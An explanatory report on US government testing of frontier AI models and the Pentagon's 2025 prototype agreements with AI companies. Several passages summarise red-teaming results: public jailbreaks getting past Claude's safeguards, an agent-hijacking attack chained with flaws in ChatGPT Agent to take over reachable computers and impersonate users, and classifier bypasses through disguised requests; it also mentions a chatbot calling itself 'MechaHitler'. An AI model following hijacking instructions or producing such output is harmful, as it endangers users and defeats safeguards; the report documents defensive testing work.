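# AI safety testing partnerships and United States defense and federal contracts

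## How the government tests AI models and how it buys them

Since 2024, the United States government has tested leading AI companies' most capable models for dangerous abilities, under voluntary agreements with several of the companies. Since 2025, the Pentagon and civilian agencies have also made purchasing deals with many of the same companies. According to one account, companies that opened their models to government testers won government business as a result, that business led them to cooperate more closely on safety, and they are now hard to displace.

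### Why officials test frontier models

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, so a frontier model from 2024 is unremarkable now. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that most frontier systems are large language models. These have learned from huge amounts of text and can write, program and answer questions about nearly anything.

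That breadth creates risks, because a model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in a hospital's software can find the same flaws for a thief, and a model that helps a graduate student with a difficult lab protocol may also help someone trying to grow a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares such models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which have civilian and military uses and fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement. The White House gave a similar reason for testing in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) highlights the plan's passage on "novel national security risks", which covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

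The risk from a model depends on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do. A model that works out why an attacker's last attempt failed and proposes a fix adds more than one that recites a textbook chapter on toxins, which the attacker could find in a library.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does much of the testing. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026). According to NIST, CAISI's cyber tests examine whether a model can research vulnerabilities, develop exploits (programs that turn a vulnerability into a break-in) and automate the surrounding work. Its biology tests cover computational skills such as predicting and designing biological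 molecules. A Biden-era memorandum separately assigned the Energy Department to test what models know about nuclear and radiological weapons, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI's current focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and lists the Energy Department among the agencies it works with.

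Developers typically give CAISI access to a model before release, often supplying a version with weaker safeguards or none. A released model will usually refuse to discuss nerve agents, so testing only that version would measure its refusals and not what it knows. Refusals matter too, but users find ways around them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

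Outsiders see little of the test results. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, described an office that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

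In June 2026 President Trump opened another route for government testing with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified process to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order creates no licensing requirement.

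The public knows even less about this route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the public has no definition of a covered model and no criteria for a trusted partner. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. In November the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

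The order also brings the government's testers and buyers closer together. CAISI is in the Commerce Department, separate from the Pentagon's buyers, while the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The Defense Department therefore helps to evaluate the models while under instructions to adopt them.

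### Test, authorization and purchase

The statement "the government approved this AI" could refer to a safety test, a security authorization, or a purchase. A safety test measures what the model can do. A security authorization depends on whether the service that delivers the model protects government data against intruders. A purchase settles who pays whom, and for what.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets common rules for assessing the security of cloud services (software that runs on a supplier's computers and reaches users over a network), so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. Under the statute that FedRAMP reproduces, a FedRAMP authorization certifies that a product has completed the program's process, and the program's own guidance now uses the term "FedRAMP Certification". FedRAMP says it does not decide whether a provider is "secure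 enough" for government use. Agencies must presume the security assessment adequate, according to the statute text on GovInfo, but they remain responsible for their own security. FedRAMP explains that an official at each agency must still accept the risk of using the service in that agency's system, with its particular data and settings. Neither the assessment nor the agency's decision involves checking whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

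The two most important buyers here are the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the General Services Administration (GSA). CDAO's *Organization* describes the office as responsible for speeding up the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. CDAO made the 2025 awards to frontier AI companies. GSA negotiates purchases on behalf of federal agencies. When it added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule, agencies gained an easy way to order them, but the listing was not itself a sale.

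Suppose a company called Larkmoor makes a frontier model and signs an agreement with CAISI, whose evaluators spend three weeks on the model and report that it writes alarmingly good exploits. At that point, no agency has paid Larkmoor, and nobody has checked how well the company protects its servers.

Larkmoor could instead skip CAISI and put its online service through FedRAMP. An independent assessor would review the service's security controls, and any agency could reuse the findings, though perhaps none would. The review would not test how the model answers questions about dangerous subjects such as anthrax.

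Or an Army command could pay Larkmoor to develop a logistics assistant that runs entirely on the Army's own computers. Larkmoor would then have revenue but no testing agreement. It would also have no FedRAMP authorization, because it wouldn't be supplying a cloud service, though the Army would still have to authorize its own system. In a real case, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, won a Pentagon contract before it had a published testing agreement.

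Two of these offices were recently renamed. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* notice. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, and its existing programs, solicitations and partnerships were to continue uninterrupted, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The renamed office's website now lists only two officials, and spokespersons would not describe its other senior posts to Vincent for *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). The 2025 agreements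 and awards use the names CAISI and CDAO, which are still more convenient.

### Memoranda, contracts and ceilings

A *memorandum of understanding* is a written statement of how two parties will cooperate. It normally creates no duty to buy or pay. A *contract* obliges one side to provide goods or work and the other to pay, and a side that fails to perform can face a legal claim. Whether a document is binding depends on its text, so one titled "memorandum" can still contain binding promises. The 2024 testing agreements were memoranda. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, covers access to models and joint research and does not mention a purchase.

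The Pentagon also uses *prototype agreements*, which are deals to develop and try out a product under its "other transaction" authority. These agreements are binding and involve money, but they fall outside most ordinary procurement rules, so lawyers don't class them as procurement contracts. News coverage usually calls them contracts anyway. The distinction hardly matters for establishing whether a company won business, but it matters more for understanding why the company won, because looser rules can leave less public information about how officials chose.

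Dollar figures need similar care. A *contract ceiling* is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The government may have legally committed less than that so far, and paid even less. Suppose Larkmoor's prototype agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, the same as each of the Pentagon's 2025 frontier AI awards. The Pentagon commits $5 million for a first project and has paid $3 million by the end of the year. A headline about "Larkmoor's $200 million contract" would give a figure more than 60 times what the company had received. A rival that had received the full $20 million allowed under its own agreement would have earned nearly seven times as much as Larkmoor.

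### The claim in four premises

The account that links testing to business contains four separate premises:

1. Companies that let the government test their models later won government business.
2. Testing helped them to win it.
3. The business in turn strengthened their cooperation with the government on safety.
4. Early suppliers are now hard to displace.

One of these claims could be false and the others still true. If testing did nothing to help companies win business, government sales could still have deepened cooperation on safety, and the early suppliers could still be entrenched. But testing would not have started the process, so the account as a whole would fail.

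Determining whether testing partners later won government business requires comparing the date of each company's first testing agreement with the date of its first sale, and deciding whether a catalogue listing, a contract ceiling or an actual payment counts as a sale. Partners that later received orders support the premise, while partners that sold nothing count against it. A company like xAI, which made a sale before its published agreement, doesn't fit the pattern. Even if every partner later made sales, that would mean little without a comparison to companies that never signed agreements. If nearly every maker of frontier models sold to the government, then nearly every testing partner did too, whether or not testing helped.

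The claim that testing *helped* is much harder to establish, because the order of events fits several explanations. Suppose Larkmoor signs with CAISI in March and wins a Pentagon award in October. CAISI's findings may have reassured the buyers. Or Larkmoor may have released one of the world's best models that February and attracted both offices, since the most capable models are the ones most worth testing and buying. Or Larkmoor may have planned all along to sell to the Pentagon and signed with CAISI to gain favor in Washington, in which case the hoped-for sale led to the test. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the sample is too small for statistics to distinguish between these explanations.

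Better evidence that testing influenced a purchase would have to come from the purchase itself. Examples include a solicitation that gave credit for CAISI testing, a selection memo that cited test results, or an official's on-the-record statement that the results had mattered. Selection criteria that didn't mention testing, or buyers who never saw the results, would be evidence against such influence. CAISI's mandate includes coordinating evaluations with the Defense Department, which gives it a way to influence purchases but doesn't show that it influenced the people who choose suppliers.

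Evidence that government business improves safety cooperation would be changes caused by the sale itself, such as contract terms that require testing or engineers who build safeguards with the agency that uses them. Unchanged testing would count against the premise, and a customer that used its influence to get safeguards removed would count against it more heavily. Increased cooperation can also have other causes. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 expanded its work with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but NIST attributed the renegotiation to Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, and did not mention sales. Cooperation could also increase without improving safety if there are more tests but nobody acts on the results.

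The last premise concerns *incumbents*, companies that already supply the government when it decides on a new purchase, and *lock-in*, which occurs when a buyer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost more than a better or cheaper rival would save. Repeated renewals don't prove lock-in, since the incumbent may simply have the best product. Stronger evidence would be an agency passing up a better or cheaper rival because switching would mean retraining staff, rebuilding the software around the model and getting the changed system authorized again. A quick, cheap replacement would be evidence against the premise. The Pentagon's decision to bar Anthropic, one of the first two testing partners, is difficult to use as such evidence because a department determined to drop a supplier may accept costs that would stop an ordinary buyer from switching.

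## What the testing agreements say

### The 2023 promises and the 2024 agreements

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of safety promises to the Biden administration, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. One promise was to "red-team" their models, which means having people attack a model to see what harm they can make it do. Under the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies committed to red-teaming by insiders and outsiders on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The text covered only future models more powerful than the best of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The red-teaming promise did not require the outsiders to come from the government.

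These promises don't help explain who later won contracts, because so many companies made them. Fifteen companies had made them by the end of 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). xAI won a Pentagon award without being among the first seven companies to make them.

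The agreements that the US AI Safety Institute announced with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024 went further because they let the government review the models themselves, as FedScoop noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. NIST said each memorandum would give the institute access to the company's "major new models" before and after release. Early access gives the company a chance to fix problems before the public encounters them, and later access lets testers try new attacks on the product people use. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute, to suggest safety improvements to the companies. NIST did not define a major model, give a minimum testing time, or mention any power to delay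 a release.

The memoranda are voluntary. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted them with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that carried penalties and was then awaiting the governor's decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level", and TechRepublic took the remark as a dig at the bill. If that reading is right, OpenAI had a reason to sign that was unrelated to government sales, since voluntary federal testing was an alternative to binding state law.

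### What the testers did in late 2024

Before the end of 2024 the institute published overviews of two tests it had carried out jointly with the British institute. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers a model that Anthropic released on October 22, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers one that OpenAI released on December 5. In each case the testers gave the company their findings before the release. The public overviews followed four weeks after Claude's release and two weeks after o1's. Both models are far behind today's, but the overviews show what a company can expect when it signs a testing agreement.

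The testers asked each model questions and usually had another model grade the answers. They also ran each model as an agent, with software tools and a task, until it finished or ran out of steps. Scientific experts watched it work. With Claude, machine learning experts also tried "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

The table lists the main scores. The comparison models were other leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For the machine learning task, 0% means no improvement and 100% means as much improvement as humans had achieved.

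| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

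Some of these gaps mean very little. The difference between 32.5% and 35% on the 40 public challenges is one challenge, and NIST warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. o1 made its clearest advance on the same set, solving 18 challenges to the next best model's 14. Three of the 18 were cryptography problems that no other model had solved.

The scores also aren't comparable between the two overviews. The upgraded Claude scored 57% on the machine learning task in its own overview. It was also one of the comparison models for o1 in December, but the best score among those models was 49%. Either the testers had changed their setup or scores vary considerably between attempts. The version of o1 they tested also had trouble using tools. They adjusted their setup to help it recover from errors, and NIST noted that a better-tuned version might do better.

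In biology, Claude scored well below human experts on most sets of questions. But when the American testers gave it bioinformatics software, it sometimes beat the experts. A test of the model alone can therefore understate what a user could do with it. The British institute did not publish its biology findings for either model.

Claude's least favorable result was on its safeguards. The American testers used public jailbreaks and got past the version they tested in most cases. The British testers routinely got past the safeguards too. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems and that companies have other defenses against misuse. It published no such test of o1, and its overview of the o1 testing covers only cyber, biology, and software and AI development.

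Neither overview sets a pass mark or recommends for or against release. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results. A Pentagon official choosing a supplier could learn from the overviews that Claude was somewhat better than its rivals at certain engineering tasks, but not whether it was fit for military use. Some defense staff saw the testing directly, since NSA experts helped with the cyber tests of o1. It is unknown whether anyone passed the findings to the Pentagon's buyers.

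### Finding and fixing flaws in 2025

By the summer of 2025 the American institute had become CAISI, and its testers were breaking into products as well as scoring models. In July they tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two new vulnerabilities, which they at first thought useless to an attacker because of the product's other defenses. But when they combined the vulnerabilities with an "agent hijacking" attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions instead of the user's, the attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the computers the agent could reach in that session and to pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one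 business day.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes related work in which government testers attacked Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from fully protected to completely unprotected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defenses. It also gave them internal documents on how the safeguards worked and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The testers found several ways past the classifiers, mostly by disguising harmful requests. Anthropic patched some of these vulnerabilities, and one attack led it to restructure its safeguards.

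Anthropic doesn't separate the American findings from the British ones, so its account doesn't show how much CAISI contributed. OpenAI attributes the attack on ChatGPT Agent to CAISI and says the British institute tested safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

These accounts are good evidence that the partnerships made some products more secure, which the 2024 scores could not show. Both companies have an interest in looking diligent, and they published the accounts on the same day. But a company has little reason to invent embarrassing flaws in its own product, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) endorsed both accounts two weeks later.

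### Testing for nuclear weapons knowledge

Testing of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks began before the company's agreement with the institute. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it could help people develop such weapons. The testing took place in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been in one before. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

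After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons rather than a subject such as nuclear medicine. The agency had prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic used it to build a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

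Those three figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were about weapons. Such conversations are rare in real use. A 300-prompt test would have included only about 80 harmless prompts, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic cleared them with a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together.

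Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the safeguard "security theater". Khlaaf argues in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a fair objection to large claims for the classifier but a weaker one to the testing, because only people who know the secrets can check whether a model has pieced any of them together, and nobody has published what the NNSA's testers found.

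The nuclear work also came closer to government use of Claude than the institute's tests did. Anthropic says the partnership is meant to assess its models for proliferation risks, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described it as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Anthropic had drawn on its partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. A week before the nuclear testing became public in November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon and the defense software company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. Testing could plausibly help with sales, because getting a model to work in a top secret system is useful experience for a seller whatever the testers conclude. However, there is no sign that the intelligence agencies relied on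 the NNSA's findings.

### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

When Axios reported on the nuclear tests just after the 2024 election, it was unclear whether the testing partnerships would survive the change of administration. Both the partnerships and the office that ran most of them survived. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025 that the office would become CAISI, and it stayed within NIST (NIST, 2025). The new name dropped the word "safety", but FedScoop judged that the office's main role was largely unchanged.

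CAISI shifted its focus to "demonstrable risks" and would look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In 2026, for instance, it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that CAISI would also oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. This made it both a tester and an ally for AI companies. A week before the announcement, Lutnick had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it."

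The office also makes agreements with companies that don't submit frontier models for testing. In February 2025 it announced a joint research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Their first product, DualChem, is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models got about half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question.

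That headline uses the center's present name, CAISSI, as does NIST on the center's own page. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the "super intelligence" in the name more aspirational than accurate. The center's duties have changed little since June 2025 and include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading *unclassified* evaluations of their models.

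### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards, and research. The agreements build on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated. NIST didn't name those partnerships, but it almost certainly meant the ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, the only earlier testing agreements with frontier developers that it had announced.

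The 2024 announcement was about safety research and cooperation with the British, while the new one is about national security and adds the aim of helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition". The center's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, so other agencies would presumably lead any classified testing. Experts from across the government give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

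Anthropic supplied unprotected versions of its models, as other developers often do. NIST said the center had done more than 40 evaluations but didn't break that total down by company or describe the results, so it doesn't show which companies cooperated most or whose models raised the most concern.

xAI already had its Pentagon award by then, so this agreement cannot have helped to win it. NIST did call all three new agreements "expanded" collaborations, which hints at some earlier contact, but it described none.

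### What each side gets, and whether purchases come into it

The companies get expert attackers who report flaws before criminals find them, and who know things about weapons and espionage that a private firm can't easily learn. They also get a friendly office in Washington and some credibility with customers. OpenAI listed "increasing adoption of AI" among the results of its work with the testers, so it saw a commercial benefit, though it did not mention government customers. In return, the companies provide unreleased models, confidential documents and engineers' time. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers at critical times. The companies also risk bad publicity, as Anthropic did when NIST published the results on Claude's safeguards.

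The government gets early access to models that could matter to national security, in versions that ordinary customers never see. In return, it gives up staff time and some secrecy, as when the NNSA shared its list of warning signs. It also depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute until after release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, although the two had worked together closely a year before. NIST's announcements describe nothing that would stop a company from doing the same to CAISI.

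NIST has not mentioned government purchases, or any preference for testing partners, in any of its announcements. The announcements are only summaries, however, and the texts of the 2024 memoranda, their renegotiated versions and the three 2026 agreements remain unpublished, as do the terms of the NNSA partnership. A clause about purchases would be surprising in a research agreement, but outsiders can't rule one out.

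The UK government addressed this question briefly in its public *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, a broader agreement that includes work on safety. Its closing lines state that it is voluntary and not legally binding, and that it "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". A similar sentence in the American agreements would rule out only a formal advantage for testing partners. Testing could still affect purchases by other routes, such as CAISI's separate agreement with GSA or the access framework of June 2026.

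## What the Pentagon agreed with four AI companies in 2025

In June and July 2025, CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, made prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had been government testing partners for most of a year. Google and xAI had no published testing agreements until May 2026. The Pentagon still gave all four prototype agreements the same $200 million ceiling and many of the same clauses.

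### How a prototype agreement works

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for advertising work, comparing bids and writing contracts. A separate law, 10 U.S.C. 4022 (*Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*), authorizes prototype agreements.

Officials must start with a project directly relevant to making the department's personnel more effective or improving its equipment and systems. The statutory definition of "prototype" covers business processes and new defense uses of commercial technology, as well as new equipment such as aircraft, so an AI company can adapt a product it already sells.

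The project must then meet at least one of four conditions:

- A "nontraditional defense contractor" or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

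A company counts as "nontraditional" if, for at least a year before the Pentagon invites proposals, it has done no defense work subject to the full Cost Accounting Standards, a demanding set of bookkeeping rules for government contractors. Large companies can qualify. Federal award records list OpenAI and Anthropic as large businesses, and list their agreements as having significant nontraditional participation.

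Next, officials look for companies. They don't have to follow the Competition in Contracting Act, which governs ordinary purchases, but they must still use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable". One common method is a *commercial solutions opening*, a standing invitation for companies to pitch products, so officials don't have to write a detailed specification and compare bids to meet it.

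Larger agreements need approval from more senior officials. If the expected cost is between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the buying organization must state in writing that the project meets one of the four conditions and that this kind of agreement is essential to its success. Until December 2024, a more senior procurement official made that decision. Above $500 million, the decision goes to a more senior official and Congress must get 30 days' notice. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but officials count each agreement separately when deciding who must approve it, according to *Prototype Other Transactions*, Defense Acquisition University's guide for Pentagon buyers. Each $200 million agreement was therefore below the threshold for notifying Congress.

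The FAR and many standard contract terms do not apply to other transactions, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Other Transactions*, so the two sides can negotiate payment, intellectual property and data rights much as private companies would. A losing competitor also cannot protest an award in the usual way. It may be able to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, can review only whether the agency should have used an ordinary contract. Spending law and the Procurement Integrity Act still apply, and agreements that pay more than $5 million must normally allow the auditor to examine the company's records.

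The Pentagon likes these agreements partly because they attract companies that don't want to rebuild their accounting systems to win a government sale. In a 2017 law, Congress directed the defense secretary to establish a preference for them in research and prototyping, where the secretary considers them appropriate. In a memo on March 6, 2025, the defense secretary went further and required commercial solutions openings and "other transaction" agreements for software, according to a press release from EdgeRunner AI (2025), a company that sells to the department.

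The university's guide also lists drawbacks. The government has to manage risk without the full FAR framework, and a badly designed project can cause problems with pricing, competition and oversight. Officials can buy the finished product without another competition if they used competitive procedures to choose the company and the prototype succeeds. This gives them a reason to hold some kind of competition at the start.

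### The awards and the money

OpenAI's agreement came first, on June 16, 2025. The next day, an official at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) said that partnerships with other frontier companies would follow within weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows" for a broad set of uses, from combat and intelligence to office work.

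The Pentagon committed far less than the headline figures. It set aside $1,999,998 for OpenAI at the time of the award, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page that reproduces federal contract data. It set aside the same amount for Anthropic, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, and for Google, according to EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025).

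xAI's award is harder to find. The agreement numbered just after Anthropic's went to AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, with the same ceiling, start date and initial commitment, as HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* records. The page doesn't mention xAI. But CDAO announced four awards, and the recipients of the other three are known, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI signed.

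The initial commitments totaled just under $8 million, about 1% of the four agreements' combined ceiling of $800 million. The Pentagon would reach that ceiling only if it exercised every option in all four agreements, and Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out that this was not guaranteed. OpenAI was then reporting annualized revenue of $10 billion, so the Pentagon's initial commitment to the company equaled less than two hours of its revenue.

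By March 31, 2026, the commitment in OpenAI's record had grown by one dollar, and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The Anthropic and AIQ Phase records date from August 2025 and would not include anything added since, but they already gave an end date of July 2027. That fits Anthropic's description of a two-year agreement, although the Pentagon estimated in its original notices that the work would finish in July 2026. None of these records shows how much the companies have received, and they may leave out money for later classified work.

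The companies could hope to earn much more than the initial sum. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon needed this type of contract to work out the scope of future partnerships, and that the project could lead to a production agreement.

### What the companies agreed to do

The 2025 announcements gave little detail about the companies' duties. More emerged in September 2026, when the news site The Intercept described more than 400 pages it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages, many of them heavily redacted, come from the agreements with all four companies and from later amendments. The Intercept is a critic of military AI and is suing OpenAI over copyright, but much of its account is quoted directly from the contracts.

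According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four agreements contain a two-way "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. One stated purpose of the briefings was to inform the "development / release of technologies". Information from the Pentagon could therefore affect which products a company built and when it released them, as well as how the military used them.

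In return, the companies would brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed, how customers were using them and where the technology was heading. They would also comment on the department's strategy for adopting frontier AI. Google's agreement included briefings, some of them classified, on how adversaries use AI, and seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join military staff in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through what they would do at each stage of an imagined crisis.

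The advice on strategy creates an obvious conflict of interest, because the companies are advising the Pentagon on adopting a product they sell. Most consultants have a similar conflict, and the Pentagon reduced it somewhat by asking four competitors instead of one. But other AI companies had no opportunity to influence the plans or read them early.

The provision also gave the Pentagon its own source of information about frontier models. CAISI could share its test findings with the department, but CDAO didn't need CAISI to learn what a new model could do, because the company had agreed to brief it on that. This makes it less likely that the buyers depended on CAISI's results once the agreements were in place, although it isn't evidence of what they read beforehand.

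Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the documents appear to be the first explicit account of how closely the companies and the Pentagon work together. Goodfriend said engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The published quotations from the documents support the claim of close cooperation better than that list of uses. They mention warfighting, intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, but not surveillance or targeting.

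### Risk forecasting as a service

The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Risk forecasting here means predicting what dangers upcoming models could bring. The Intercept quotes no definition of threat ideation, but the phrase normally refers to organized brainstorming about how an attacker might cause harm. According to the contracts, the Pentagon bought these services because frontier labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can anticipate what is coming next. The Pentagon wanted to avoid "strategic surprise" and reduce the risks from models close to release.

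Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary company from earlier, expects its autumn model to be unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations. Its researchers could tell the Pentagon in June, and might then spend a day with military engineers working out which bases depend on that software and how an enemy would attack it. The bases could start repairs before anyone outside Larkmoor had used the model.

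CAISI couldn't give that kind of warning through testing alone, because it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. But in a CAISI test, government staff examine the model themselves, whereas the company makes the forecast about its own product. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the arrangement for that reason.

The clause shows that the Pentagon had become willing to pay for safety expertise. The skills overlap with those companies use to prepare for government tests, such as thinking like an attacker and estimating what a model will soon be able to do. A company that had spent years on such work could plausibly make a better offer. No separate price for the forecasts is public, so they could have been a large part of the work or a minor extra.

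The clause is much weaker evidence that safety expertise determined who won. It covers all four companies, including xAI, which had no published testing agreement and whose chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler" days before the award. The justification also attributes forecasting skill to frontier labs in general. If the Pentagon assumed that any company able to build a frontier model could also forecast its risks, a company's record of working with CAISI would have given it little advantage.

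### Amendments and redactions

After 2025, new versions of the agreements added to what the Pentagon was buying, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

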